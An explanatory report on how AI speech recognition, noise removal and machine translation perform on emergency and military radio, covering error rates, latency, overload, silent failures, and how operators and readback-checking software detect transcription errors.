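Removing noise before speech recognition often makes the transcript worse. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) recorded 500 mock medical consultations and added hospital noise, short bangs and beeps, or electronic hiss, each at three levels. They ran every version through four recognisers, with and without a volume-control noise remover.

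The noise remover increased the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. With loud hospital noise, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Even on recordings without added noise, error rates rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points. Modern recognisers are trained on a lot of noisy speech, so they can often handle noise better than the distortions noise removal introduces. The researchers' company makes one of the four recognisers, but error rates also rose for the other three.

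That test covered only one noise remover, and others can help. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) tested three noise removers on speech recorded inside MRI scanners, in most cases after conventional processing had reduced the noise. One lowered the WER in 11 of 15 comparisons, though the median change was only about 0.2 points. Another raised it in nine and lowered it in five. The effect depended on the recordings and the recogniser, and predicted sound quality was not a reliable guide to it.

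None of these recordings came from a radio, but the results support the Chicago researchers' doubt that noise removal would help much with police traffic. A control room that wants filtered sound for its dispatchers can still give the recogniser the unfiltered copy, unless the recogniser does better with filtered sound in a test on local recordings.

### What a listener learns from the rest of the sound

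A PASS alarm makes a message harder to understand, but it also signals that a firefighter is in trouble. If a noise remover deletes the alarm, the dispatcher may hear the words better but miss the emergency. In the 2008 test, listeners understood very few words over the low-air alarm. However, Atkinson and Catellier noted, without scoring it, that both analogue and enhanced P25 preserved the alarm well enough for a listener to identify its type.

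The same risk probably applies to gunfire and engines. A system that learns to remove slamming doors might well remove gunshots, and one that removes steady engine noise could hide the moment the engine stops. A watch officer who hears a boat's engine cut out during a routine message has reason to ask about it. These are inferences from how noise removal works, not measured failures. A buyer could test for these failures by asking listeners what is happening around the speaker, as well as which words they heard.

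A voice also carries information about the speaker. *PASE* (2025), a study of generative noise removal, distinguishes errors that change the words from errors that change the speaker's characteristics. It explains that systems that encode speech with a limited set of codes discard details of pitch and timbre, which make a voice recognisable. On a military net, where call signs change, a familiar voice can help an operator tell who is speaking. A rise in pitch can also be an early sign of fear. If the software removes that rise, a dispatcher who would otherwise have sent help may believe an officer who says "I'm fine".

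### Text sent instead of voice

Military units at the edge of a network often have slow or intermittent connections. *AI-enabled Audio and Chat Collaboration Services* (2024), a paper from the military communications conference MILCOM, describes an application that reduces the load on such networks by turning speech into text before sending it. The application can use either Whisper or Vosk to recognise speech. The recipient can read the message or have a speech synthesiser read it aloud. The researchers evaluated both recognisers' accuracy and use of computing resources, which are scarce in the field.

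Text can take far less data than speech. The Nora Jane's distress call has about 190 characters, or roughly 1,500 bits as plain text. Speaking it takes about 12 seconds, or about 86,000 bits at P25's 7,200 bits per second. The text is more than fifty times smaller, before counting the addressing data that a network adds. A text message can also be held until the connection returns.

The drawback is that the receiver may have no audio to check. As with a translated synthetic voice, a wrong digit then arrives without any static or hesitation that might make the receiver doubt it. Readback can still catch the error if the sender compares the returned number with the one they meant, not with the faulty transcript on their own screen. Sending the audio later, when the connection allows, would at least preserve it for replay.

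Yi and Kim's codec would need only about 2,300 bits for the same 12 seconds, not much more than the text. It would keep some of the speaker's pitch and timing, but it can replace one clear consonant with another. Text may be safer for sending a position if the sender reads it before it goes out, because a wrong digit is visible on the screen. However, a soldier under fire may not have the time or the free hand needed for that check.

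### Speech translation

Many speech translators run three programs in sequence. A recogniser transcribes the speech, a second program translates the text, and a synthesiser reads the translation aloud. An early error can therefore reach the operator as a fluent sentence. If a Spanish-speaking skipper says "no podemos gobernar" ("we cannot steer") and the recogniser misses the word "no", the correct translation of the remaining words is "we can steer", the opposite of what the skipper said.

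Numbers are also vulnerable to mistranslation, because languages build them differently. The German for 25 is "five and twenty", so a translator that mishandles the parts could produce 52. In French, 92 is "four twenty twelve", and a pause in the middle could turn it into 80 and 12. Speaking digit by digit, as radio procedure requires, avoids both problems, but a frightened caller may not do it.

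Vendors and agencies mostly report gains in speed. According to Computer Weekly, Motorola Solutions presents its call translation as a way to avoid language barriers that add an average of 70 seconds to an emergency call. Casey Allo, who heads emergency communications in Lee County, Florida, praises the product for translating what callers say "word for word", but a dispatcher who doesn't speak the caller's language can't judge whether the translation is right. CISA's 70% figure for Orleans Parish is also about speed. Neither figure measures how often the software translates negations or numbers correctly.

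A rough translation could still be very valuable to a caller who would otherwise wait for an interpreter. "Fire" and a street name are enough to send an engine, and an interpreter can check the details while it is on the way. Relying on the translation alone is riskier when the next step depends on one small word, as with "he is breathing" and "he is not breathing". Before using a machine translator, a service could have native speakers read sentences like these over its own radios and telephones, and have bilingual listeners count how many negations, numbers and place names were translated correctly.

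## Delay and loss of service

A correct transcript can still mislead an operator if it arrives late, and software may stop working without giving any sign. Some speech recognisers tested in 2026 can show most words within about a third of a second. A prototype that turned public safety radio traffic into written alerts took about a minute. Radio itself also adds delay. In laboratory tests by NIST, the US standards institute, the time from pressing the button to intelligible speech at the other end ranged from about 0.2 seconds on simple analogue radios to 1.3 seconds on one digital system. No study appears to have measured how delay from AI affects emergency crews or soldiers, so the harms described below are inferred from how radio works.

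### Three delays on one timeline

Mouth-to-ear delay is the time from when a sound enters the sender's radio to when it leaves the receiver's radio. Access time is the time from when the sender presses the talk button to when intelligible speech gets through. Text delay is the time from when a word ends in the received audio to when it appears on the operator's screen.

The timeline below follows the word "hold" over a trunked P25 system, in which a computer assigns the channels. The radio delays come from NIST's tests, but the length of the word (0.4 seconds) and the text delay (one second) are invented.

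| Time in seconds | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | The officer presses the button | Access time begins |
| 0.64 | The system is ready and the officer starts to say "hold" | Mouth-to-ear delay begins |
| 1.00 | The dispatcher hears the start of "hold" | Access time and mouth-to-ear delay end |
| 1.40 | The dispatcher hears the end of "hold" | Text delay begins |
| 2.40 | "Hold" appears on the screen | Text delay ends |

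NIST calls the first 0.64 seconds the access delay, which is how long a speaker has to wait after pressing the button for the start of the message to get through. An officer who talks immediately loses that much speech, which is enough to cut the "no" from "no shots fired". Trunked radios often beep when the computer has assigned a channel, but the beep doesn't guarantee that every part of the system is ready to carry speech.

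### How NIST measures radio delay

Frey, Pieper and Thompson (2018) measured mouth-to-ear delay with a computer that played four sentences into one radio and recorded what came out of another (*Mission Critical Voice QoE Mouth-to-Ear Latency Measurement Methods*). A digital radio's vocoder changes the detailed shape of the sound wave, so the researchers compared only how the loudness rose and fell, and found the time shift that best aligned the two patterns. They then subtracted the 22 milliseconds (ms) that their equipment added. Speech took about 200 ms directly between two handheld radios and 400 to 420 ms through a trunked system. A field test with the radios at separate sites gave nearly the same results, so distance added almost no delay.

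Access delay is harder to measure because it depends on whether a listener would understand the first word. In *Mission Critical Voice Quality of Experience Access Time Measurement Methods*, Pieper, Frey and colleagues (2019) sent single words such as "west" through a radio and used a small circuit to press the transmit button. The circuit first pressed the button so late that the radio lost the word, then pressed it 20 ms earlier at each step. They recorded each word 30 times per step and assessed whether it was intelligible using software that estimates scores on the Modified Rhyme Test.

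If t is how long the speaker waits after pressing the button, intelligibility follows an S-shaped curve:

I(t) = I₀ / (1 + e^((t − t₀)/λ))

Here I₀ is the intelligibility once the radio is fully ready, t₀ is the wait that gives half of it, and λ is a negative number that sets how steep the curve is. The wait needed to reach a share α of I₀ is therefore:

t = t₀ + λ × ln((1 − α)/α)

For two analogue radios in direct contact, t₀ was 71 ms and λ was −35 ms, so the speaker had to wait about 148 ms before talking to reach 90% of full intelligibility.

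Adding the mouth-to-ear delay gives the access time. The table shows NIST's results in milliseconds for a first word with an estimated rhyme-test score of 0.85. Some totals differ by 1 ms because of rounding.

| Radio | Mouth-to-ear delay | Access delay | Access time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue, radio to radio | 77 | 137 | 213 |
| Analogue, through a repeater | 79 | 286 | 365 |
| P25, radio to radio | 221 | 72 | 292 |
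| P25 trunked, Phase 1 | 357 | 640 | 997 |
| P25 trunked, Phase 2 | 576 | 692 | 1,268 |
| Push-to-talk app on LTE, a mobile broadband network | Not reported | 104 | Not reported |

The LTE figure comes from a later test, which Greene, Frey and colleagues (2020) describe in *Mission Critical Voice Quality of Experience Access Time Measurement Method Addendum*. They had changed the test recordings, and the access time for direct (radio-to-radio) P25 was 127 ms, compared with 72 ms in the earlier test. LTE therefore granted access about as quickly as direct P25 and much more quickly than trunked P25. But the LTE apps were early prototypes, so current products may perform differently. In the same test, encryption added 80 to 110 ms to the access time of P25 radios. Pieper and colleagues measured systems with few users. They expected access to take longer on busy systems but did not test this.

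3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, defines access time more narrowly, as ending when the user gets the signal to start speaking, whether or not the first word then gets through. Its specification for mission-critical push-to-talk, TS 22.179, limits this time to 300 ms in 95% of requests and mouth-to-ear delay to 300 ms in 95% of transmissions. If the network has to set up a group call first, the limit for end-to-end access time is 1,000 ms. These limits apply to broadband systems, and both trunked P25 systems in the table would exceed the mouth-to-ear limit. A noise remover or translator that delayed speech by 300 ms would use up the whole mouth-to-ear allowance before the network added any delay.

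### Why AI adds delay

A recogniser has to collect some sound before it can produce text, and then it needs time to compute. If it runs in a remote data centre, the audio and the text also have to cross a network. The text may not be final when it arrives, because later sound can change the most likely reading of an earlier word.

In *Confucius4-R2T2*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recogniser transcribing "I have two cats". After about half a second of audio, its best guess was "I have to". It then changed to "I have too" and settled on "I have two" at 0.8 seconds. A person watching the screen sees the words change, but the harm is greater if another program has already acted on the first version, because a dispatcher can't easily withdraw an alert that has gone out to ten crews.

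Huang and colleagues trained a speech recogniser never to change text it has already released. They ran an existing model, Qwen3-ASR, on longer and longer portions of each recording and noted which early outputs agreed with its final transcript. They then retrained the model to release only such text and otherwise output a marker that means "wait". When sound arrived in 160 ms pieces, the original model's average error rate across 13 English and Chinese test sets was 21.0%. The retrained model's rate was 5.8% or 6.4%, depending on whether it held back its latest text for one more update. The original model needed two-second pieces to reach 5.25%.

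Stable text can still be wrong. If the retrained model transcribes "five" as "nine", the error stays on the screen, whereas a recogniser that revises its output might correct it. A person reading along may find a provisional word in grey more useful than a late word or an early one that can't change. Software that sends alerts or fills in forms should probably wait for the final text.

### Waiting for context or answering fast

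*Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (Jia, Tamm and Van hamme, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of this trade-off between delay and accuracy. The recogniser processed audiobook recordings in chunks of 768 ms. It could transcribe each chunk immediately, wait for later chunks, or wait only when a small classifier predicted that later audio would correct a word.

| Setting | Word error rate (WER) | Mean delay (ms) | Median delay (ms) | Delay that 10% of words exceeded (ms) |
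|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 8.5% | 240 | 238 | 696 |
| Always wait for one more chunk | 6.7% | 813 | 860 | 1,298 |
| Always wait for four more chunks | 6.5% | 2,490 | 2,910 | 3,518 |
| Wait only when more sound should help | 6.5% | 630 | 306 | 2,800 |
| The same, but for one chunk at most | 6.8% | 362 | 328 | 964 |

The word error rate (WER) was 4.5% when the whole recording was available from the start. Waiting for the first extra chunk brought most of the improvement, while waiting for three more tripled the delay and lowered the WER by only another 0.2 percentage points. *StreamAlign* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with only a marginal improvement in WER when the chunk was doubled from 160 to 320 ms.

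Selective waiting had the lowest median delay, but one word in ten took more than 2.8 seconds. Those words were the hardest for the software to recognise, and on the radio they could well include a vessel's name or a position. A service should therefore ask a vendor for the delay of the slowest words as well as the typical delay. The figures cover only correctly recognised words and exclude computing time. Another type of recogniser in the same comparison had a WER of 6.7% and a mean delay of 327 ms, with only 10% of its words taking longer than 656 ms. The choice of recogniser design therefore matters as much as the waiting rule.

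Waiting for more audio may improve transcription less for radio than for audiobooks. On recordings from the public where the word error rate was already 37.5%, Jia and colleagues found that a second extra chunk brought no improvement. They attribute the remaining errors to the difference between those recordings and the training data, which extra context can't fix. Unmodified recognisers had an even higher error rate on Chicago police radio. Later words also rarely help with recognising digits.

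On good audio, transcription can be fast without losing much accuracy. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a low-latency setting that showed text in under 300 ms, with a relative increase in English errors of about 14%. The developers ran it on a powerful data-centre processor and measured the delay until a word first appeared on the screen. Huang and colleagues instead measured the delay until the text could no longer change, and they left out time spent on computing, queues, networks and display. Delays from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless they are measured between the same events.

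### A minute from radio message to alert

The Purdue system that searched Indiana radio traffic for crashes shows how much time the rest of a system can add. Gartner and colleagues timed 270 of its email alerts between June and October 2025, and the delay from the end of a transmission averaged 59 seconds. The system was a prototype for traffic management, where a one-minute delay is often acceptable because queues of cars take longer than that to form. The same delay would be far too long for a dispatcher who needs to know that an officer has asked for help.

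The report gives conflicting figures for the slower alerts. According to its summary, 90% arrived within 96 seconds, but a later passage gives 90 seconds. Elsewhere, the researchers call 96 seconds an upper tolerance limit, meaning that they were 99% confident that 90% of all alerts would arrive within that time. Most likely, 90 seconds describes the alerts they timed and 96 seconds is a cautious limit for the system in general. One passage also measures the delay from the beginning of the transmission instead of the end, a difference of only 3 to 10 seconds for most transmissions.

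Gartner and colleagues found that using a faster speech recogniser made little difference to the overall delay, so the recogniser was probably not the main cause. The system began to transcribe only after a transmission had ended, and its alerts went through several cloud and office programs before reaching an inbox. The researchers think network delays explain the few alerts that took more than two minutes. A buyer would learn more by timing the whole system, from a test message on the radio to text on the dispatcher's screen, than by timing the recogniser alone.

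### When the voice itself is late

AI in the channel delays the conversation itself. When a dispatcher asks a question over the trunked Phase 1 system, the officer hears the end of it after 0.36 seconds. If the officer then takes one second to press the button, the dispatcher hears the answer one second after that, having waited about 2.4 seconds in silence. A noise remover or translator that adds one second in each direction increases the wait to 4.4 seconds. The dispatcher may assume that nobody heard the question and repeat it just as the officer starts to answer, so that one transmission blocks the other.

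The delay also holds up urgent orders. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in each extra second before its driver hears "stop".

Translation makes the choice between speed and context harder because languages put words in different orders. A German skipper who says "wir sinken nicht" ("we are not sinking") puts the negation last. A translator that starts speaking before it hears "nicht" would say "we are sinking", and it can't erase spoken words as it could text. Waiting for the end of the sentence reduces this risk but delays the translation.

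### When the text is out of date

When AI runs alongside the radio channel, it doesn't delay the voice, but its text arrives later, so the danger is that the operator acts on outdated text. For example, if an incident commander changes an order after five seconds and the text delay is eight seconds, the original order appears as text three seconds after the commander changed it.

| Seconds | On the radio | Newest line on the screen |
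|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Engine four, proceed" | Nothing |
| 5 | "Engine four, hold" | Nothing |
| 8 | Silence | "Engine four, proceed" |
| 13 | Silence | "Engine four, hold" |

The first order, "proceed", appears on the screen three seconds after the commander cancelled it and remains the newest line for five seconds. A dispatcher who heard both orders will probably not be misled, but a dispatcher who was busy on another channel and looks at the screen at ten seconds sees only "proceed" and might pass it on to the crew.

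Varying delays can cause a more lasting error. Two messages appear in the wrong order when the first is delayed longer than the second by more than the time between them. With delays like those in Indiana, "proceed" might take 90 seconds to appear and "hold" only 50. If the speaker sent "hold" 5 seconds after "proceed", the screen would show "hold" first and "proceed" 35 seconds later, so "proceed" would look like the latest order. Sorting the lines by when people spoke and showing how old each one is would prevent this confusion, but "hold" would still take 50 seconds to appear.

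Even without delay, a partial transcript can mislead. "Engine four, proceed" may be the start of "Engine four, proceed no further". A display that marks whether the speaker is still transmitting would give the reader a reason to wait.

### Overload during a large incident

A speech recogniser that works well on an ordinary day can fall behind during a disaster, when people talk more on every channel. Jia and colleagues measured 0.4 to 0.6 seconds of computing for each second of speech on a single older graphics card. Suppose a control room uses software that needs 0.5 seconds per second of speech to transcribe five channels. If people talk 15% of the time on each channel, every second adds 0.375 seconds of work and the software keeps up easily. If a major fire raises that to 60%, every second adds 1.5 seconds of work, so the backlog grows by half a second each second. After ten minutes, a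 new message waits five minutes for its transcript. Once traffic returns to normal, the software needs another eight minutes to catch up.

A test with little radio traffic would not reveal this problem, so a service should also play recordings of its busiest incident through the software at their original speed. Extra computing capacity helps, and cloud companies can often supply it quickly, but a large storm may raise demand in many control rooms at once. The software could also skip old messages to keep the text current, as long as it marks the gap.

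Long transmissions can also overload some recognisers. Huang and colleagues explain that the usual streaming version of Qwen3-ASR processes all the audio received so far at every update. If a stuck button transmitted for ten minutes, each update would therefore take more computation than the last. Their own version limits the computation by keeping at most the latest 16 seconds of audio.

Overload has caused serious problems in dispatch systems without AI. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service introduced a computerised dispatch system that lost track of where its ambulances were. It generated error messages faster than staff could clear them, and the growing queue slowed the system further. The radio network can also cause delays, with or without AI, because when every channel in a trunked system is in use, the next person who tries to transmit has to wait.

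### Outages and silent failure

If a speech recogniser runs in a remote data centre, a broken internet connection stops the transcripts, but operators can still hear the channel. If AI processes the audio before operators hear it, a failure may cut off the voice as well, unless the system automatically switches back to the original audio.

Control rooms already depend on software that can fail in many places at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted 911 services in several American states. There seems to be no public account of an outage of AI transcription on emergency or military radio, but few services use it, and a short failure might never be reported.

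In NIST's tests, prototype LTE apps stopped so often that Greene and colleagues wrote a program to restart them, while conventional radios rarely failed repeatedly. A few LTE recordings also had gaps in the middle of a word. The apps date from 2020 or earlier, so these results don't show how reliable current apps are.

A silent failure is more dangerous than a visible crash because the operator doesn't know to stop relying on the software. If the recogniser stops or somebody unplugs its audio cable, the operator sees the same empty screen as on a quiet channel, even during a distress call.

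An alarm that sounds after a long silence works only on busy channels. If transmissions arrive at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). On a channel that averages one transmission every two minutes, the chance that any given ten minutes will be silent is 0.7%, so such a gap is worth checking. If the average is one an hour, the chance of two silent hours is 14%, and a two-hour alarm would often sound when nothing was wrong. Real traffic comes in bursts, which makes long gaps more common than the formula predicts.

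Greene and colleagues used a more reliable check for their radios. Every test recording contained a known word at a known time, and their software flagged a failure if the received sound was too quiet at that point. A control room could adapt this by feeding a short recorded phrase into the recogniser every few minutes and sounding an alarm if the expected text doesn't appear. The phrase should enter at the same point as the radio audio, because a test that starts further along wouldn't detect an unplugged cable. The test phrase also needs a label that keeps it out of the incident log.

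## Detection: how an operator notices an error

An operator notices an error when something contradicts the AI's output, such as the voice they heard, the caller's answer to a readback or a bearing from a direction finder. Such a check is useful only if it doesn't depend on that output. Most of the evidence on how well people and software catch errors comes from telephone calls and air traffic control. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, software recognised cardiac arrests sooner than emergency dispatchers, but showing dispatchers its alerts did not significantly improve how well they recognised arrests themselves. On recordings of Icelandic air traffic, software found 82% of wrong or missing readbacks, but two thirds of its alerts were false.

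### What each check can catch

Suppose again that the Nora Jane's skipper gives a latitude of "five one degrees two five minutes north" and the transcript is wrong.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own hearing | "Two nine" on the screen after the operator clearly heard "two five" | A digit that static also hid from the operator |
| Readback | A wrong number that the skipper hears and corrects | A wrong number that the operator never read back |
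| Model confidence | A digit with a low score | A wrong digit with a high score |
| Range check | "Nine one degrees" | "Two nine minutes" |
| Independent data | A position that conflicts with a bearing or a satellite fix | An error that happens to fit the other data |

A range check tests whether a value is possible. Latitude never exceeds 90 degrees and minutes stop at 59, so software can reject "nine one degrees north" without the audio. It would accept "two nine minutes" because 29 is within range. One wrong digit can turn the Nora Jane's latitude into 36 other values, and a range check catches only five of them: 91 degrees, and 65, 75, 85 or 95 minutes. Plotting the position on a chart catches many more, including most errors in the degrees, but all nine possible errors in the last digit still put the boat at sea, within five nautical miles of its true position.

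An operator can catch some of these small errors by checking the transcript against data from another instrument. For example, a distress button can send a satellite position, which never passes through the recogniser. A direction finder can also help, depending on where it is. From a station 10 miles north and 17 miles east of the boat, the bearing to the false position differs from the true bearing by about 11 degrees, which a watch officer could notice. The two bearings are identical from a station due north of the boat, because both positions lie on the same line from the station.

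Readback catches a software transcription error only if the operator reads from the text the software produced. If the watch officer instead repeats "two five" from memory, the skipper will confirm it, even if the software has put "two nine" into the form that goes to the lifeboat.

### Why a check has to be independent

Let t be the chance that the transcript gets a critical item wrong and h the chance that the listener would mishear it unaided. Let a be the share of the transcript's errors that the listener adopts after seeing them. The chance that both end up wrong is:

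P(both wrong) = t × (a + (1 − a) × h)

Suppose the transcript is wrong on 5% of items, and so is a listener who ignores the screen. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items, or one in 400. If the listener adopts half of the transcript's errors, this rises to 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 2.6%, or about one in 38. If the listener adopts all of them, it rises to 5%, and listening catches none of the transcript's errors.

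Errors that an operator adopts from the on-screen transcript are harder to notice than independent ones. When two people or programs make mistakes independently, they often make different ones, such as "two nine" and "two one", and the conflict shows that something is wrong. An adopted error matches the screen exactly, so there is no conflict to alert the operator.

The 0.25% figure assumes independent errors, which is too optimistic for most radio traffic because the same static affects both the listener and the recogniser. Suppose each gets 41% of items wrong in the noisiest tenth of the traffic and 1% wrong in the rest. Each then averages a 5% error rate, but both are wrong on about 1.7% of items (0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01²). That is nearly seven times 0.25%, even if the listener never looks at the transcript.

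Independent checking also takes time. If each of the two has a 5% error rate, exactly one of them is wrong for about 9.5% of items. The Nora Jane's call has four critical items, so the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.905⁴ ≈ 33%. An operator who queried every conflict would have to replay the recording or ask a question after about one such call in three. That may be acceptable for distress calls, but hardly for every routine message on a busy police channel.

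A summary made from the transcript adds no independent check. If the transcript has "two nine", a summary program will normally copy it, a form-filling program will enter it in the incident record, and a mapping program will put a pin there. The operator then sees the same position in four places. This shows only that the later programs copied the number correctly, but it is easy to mistake for confirmation of the position. The chance that the position is wrong is still at least 5%, and slightly more if any of those programs adds an error.

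A second recogniser that works on the original audio is a better check, but it receives the same static and may have been trained on similar recordings. A control room could measure its value by counting how often both recognisers give the same wrong digit.

### Model confidence as a warning

Model confidence, a recogniser's score for its own output, could draw the operator's attention to doubtful messages, but choosing a threshold is difficult. Gartner and colleagues examined Whisper's confidence scores for Indiana public safety radio at three monitoring sites.

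| Site | A quarter of scores were below | Median score | A quarter of scores were above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary | 38.21% | 46.36% | 54.61% |
| Tippecanoe | 40.97% | 51.03% | 62.65% |
| Indianapolis | 43.82% | 52.33% | 62.05% |

Discarding everything below 40% would remove more than a quarter of the transmissions at Gary and less than a quarter at each of the other sites. A 50% threshold would remove more than half at Gary and less than half at each of the others. Gartner and colleagues suspect Gary has more static, non-speech noise and very short transmissions. They warn that a threshold that suits Tippecanoe could discard valid but poor-quality audio at Gary.

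The confidence scores of short messages fell into two groups, high for clear routine phrases such as "10-4" and "copy that" and low for static and unintelligible fragments. Scores varied less as messages became longer. The researchers concluded that filtering by confidence and word count removes much of the noise. That helps a traffic centre search for crashes, but comparing confidence with length and site doesn't show whether a high-scoring digit is correct. A phrase can also score high simply because it is common, as with Whisper's invented "thank you".

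A confidence score for a whole message can hide one doubtful word. If 30 of the 31 words in the Nora Jane's call score 95% and the last digit of the latitude scores 40%, the average is still 93%. A display that marks the doubtful digit would be much more useful to the watch officer than one that scores only the whole call.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* deals with the same averaging problem in tests of software that extracts instructions from air traffic messages. Forty controllers rated how serious an error in each kind of information would be, and the researchers turned the ratings into weights. They then combined the items in a way that lets one serious error pull down the whole score:

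score = exp(Σ wᵢ × ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of an item, mᵢ is 1 if the software got it right and 0 if not, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. When the software changed flight level 240 to 250, this score was 0.02, while an ordinary weighted average was 0.68. The score also agreed better with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.59 for the weighted average. Calculating mᵢ requires the correct answer, so an operator can't use the score on a live call, but a buyer could use it to compare products.

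Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the actual chance of being right, so that 80% of the words with a score of 80% are correct. A tester can sort words into groups with similar scores and calculate the average gap:

gap = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of words in group b and N is the total. Suppose that a control room checks 1,000 digits by hand. The recogniser gave 600 of them a score of about 95%, and 90% of these were correct. It gave the other 400 a score of about 60%, and 70% of these were correct. The gap is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

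A small gap between the scores and the measured accuracy doesn't by itself make the score a good warning. In this example, a rule that flagged every digit in the low-scoring group would catch 120 of the 180 wrong digits, but it would also flag 280 correct ones and miss the 60 wrong digits in the high-scoring group. Rescaling the scores to close the gap wouldn't change which digits the rule flags. The control room would have to repeat the test at each site and after each change of recogniser or radio equipment.

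*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* also proposes a calibration test for severity. Software rates the risk in a pilot's readback of an instruction as correct, high, critical or extreme. The "dangerous downgrade rate" is the share of cases where the software rates the risk below the reference rating. A second measure gives more weight to larger mistakes, so calling an extreme error "correct" counts for more than calling a critical error "high". Because both measures count only underestimates, software that rated everything "extreme" would get a perfect result, so a tester also needs to count false alerts.

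### Software that checks readbacks

Air traffic control is a good place to test automatic readback checking, because pilots must repeat instructions that affect safety and controllers must correct any errors. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues) summarises studies from the 1990s, which found that controllers caught 90% of readback errors during the cruising part of a flight, 63% around the tower and 50% on approach. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) reports that a later study of approach control, which used different methods, found that controllers left up to 92% of errors uncorrected.

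Chen and colleagues designed a readback checker at MITRE, an American research organisation, for the Federal Aviation Administration. A speech recogniser transcribes the controller and the pilot, and the software uses the aircraft's call sign to match each instruction with its readback. It extracts the meaning of both, compares them, and raises an alert if they conflict or if no readback follows.

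It is hard to decide which differences between an instruction and its readback matter. In one exchange at Kennedy airport in New York, the controller told a pilot to "taxi right" on taxiway Alfa and stop before Juliet. The pilot read the instruction back in a different order and left out the right turn, and the controller accepted it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the turn was obvious to anyone with an airport map. They also estimate that only about one in 163,000 uncorrected readback errors leads to an aircraft entering a runway without permission. Software that treated every difference as an emergency would therefore interrupt controllers constantly for little benefit.

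Ten retired controllers helped with the design. They wanted the screen to show the difference between the instruction and the readback, and they liked the idea of delaying the alert so that the controller could correct the pilot first. They rejected a feature that would suggest what to say next because it took too much of the decision away from the controller. The researchers had also offered to display the recogniser's confidence, but the group did not consider this essential.

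Helmke and colleagues tested a readback-error checker on 7.7 hours of speech from Icelandic air traffic recorded in 2020. The recordings contained about 2,200 exchanges, of which 87 had a readback error. About half of the errors were missing readbacks, and controllers left 22% of all the errors uncorrected. The researchers ran the same rules on three versions of the material, which separates transcription errors from interpretation errors.

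| What the rules received | Errors found, of 87 | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcript, meaning extracted by software | 72 | 163 | 69% |
| Human transcript, meaning extracted by software | 82 | 113 | 58% |
| Human transcript, meaning marked by people | 84 | 19 | 18% |

Correcting the transcribed words removed 50 of the 163 false alerts, and correcting their interpretation removed another 94. Most of the false alerts therefore came from misinterpretation, and better speech recognition alone would not have removed them. For example, the software failed to connect "zero eight three eight or later" with the point the aircraft had to cross at or after that time.

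The researchers also trained a neural network to review the readbacks that the rules had flagged as wrong. The network removed 18 false alerts but also one real error, leaving 71 detected errors and 145 false alerts. The gain was modest, as one would expect when the second check uses the same automatic transcript as the first.

The combined system raised about 28 alerts per hour of speech, 19 of them false. Helmke and colleagues compare its detection rate of 82% with the 50% to 63% for tower and approach controllers, but the Icelandic recordings came from cruising flights, where the older figure for controllers was 90%. The overall rate also doesn't show how many of the uncorrected errors the software found, which is more important. In a separate exercise, six controllers acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of them with errors. The system again found 82% of the errors, but only 13% of its alerts were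 false, because errors were far more common than in real traffic.

More recent work uses language models. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system classified readbacks with 91% accuracy and corrected 97% of faulty ones. The system can also label an exchange "unknown" instead of forcing it into a familiar category, which suits radio traffic with half-finished messages. The test used partly synthetic exchanges, so it doesn't show how many false alerts the system would raise on a live channel.

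Emergency services would probably find readback checking harder than these results suggest. The Icelandic recogniser had a word error rate of about 3% for controllers and 10% for pilots, compared with 27% for the recogniser trained on Chicago police radio. Police officers also often acknowledge an order with "ten four" instead of repeating it, so an alert for every missing readback would be useless. Checking could work better for a few fixed exchanges, such as reporting a distress position or requesting medical evacuation, where a service can require a full readback.

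### The Copenhagen trial

An accurate warning doesn't help if the operator ignores it. The best evidence on this comes from a trial on emergency telephone calls, which Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Software monitored calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, it estimated the chance that the patient's heart had stopped, and raised an alert when the estimate passed a threshold.

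The software randomly assigned 5,242 calls with a suspected cardiac arrest to two groups. In one group, the dispatcher saw a prominent alert on the main screen and could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. In the other, the software recorded the alert but did not show it. The researchers then excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already begun resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

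| Result | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to the software's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Mean time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after it appeared. Those who didn't see it took about 22 seconds from the same point, so the alert hardly changed their response. In 22 calls, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the arrest.

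The trial does not rule out a benefit from alerts. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these cardiac arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The results fit anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The analysis also left out arrests that the software missed. Dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts what to listen for, which would have helped them in calls where the alert was hidden.

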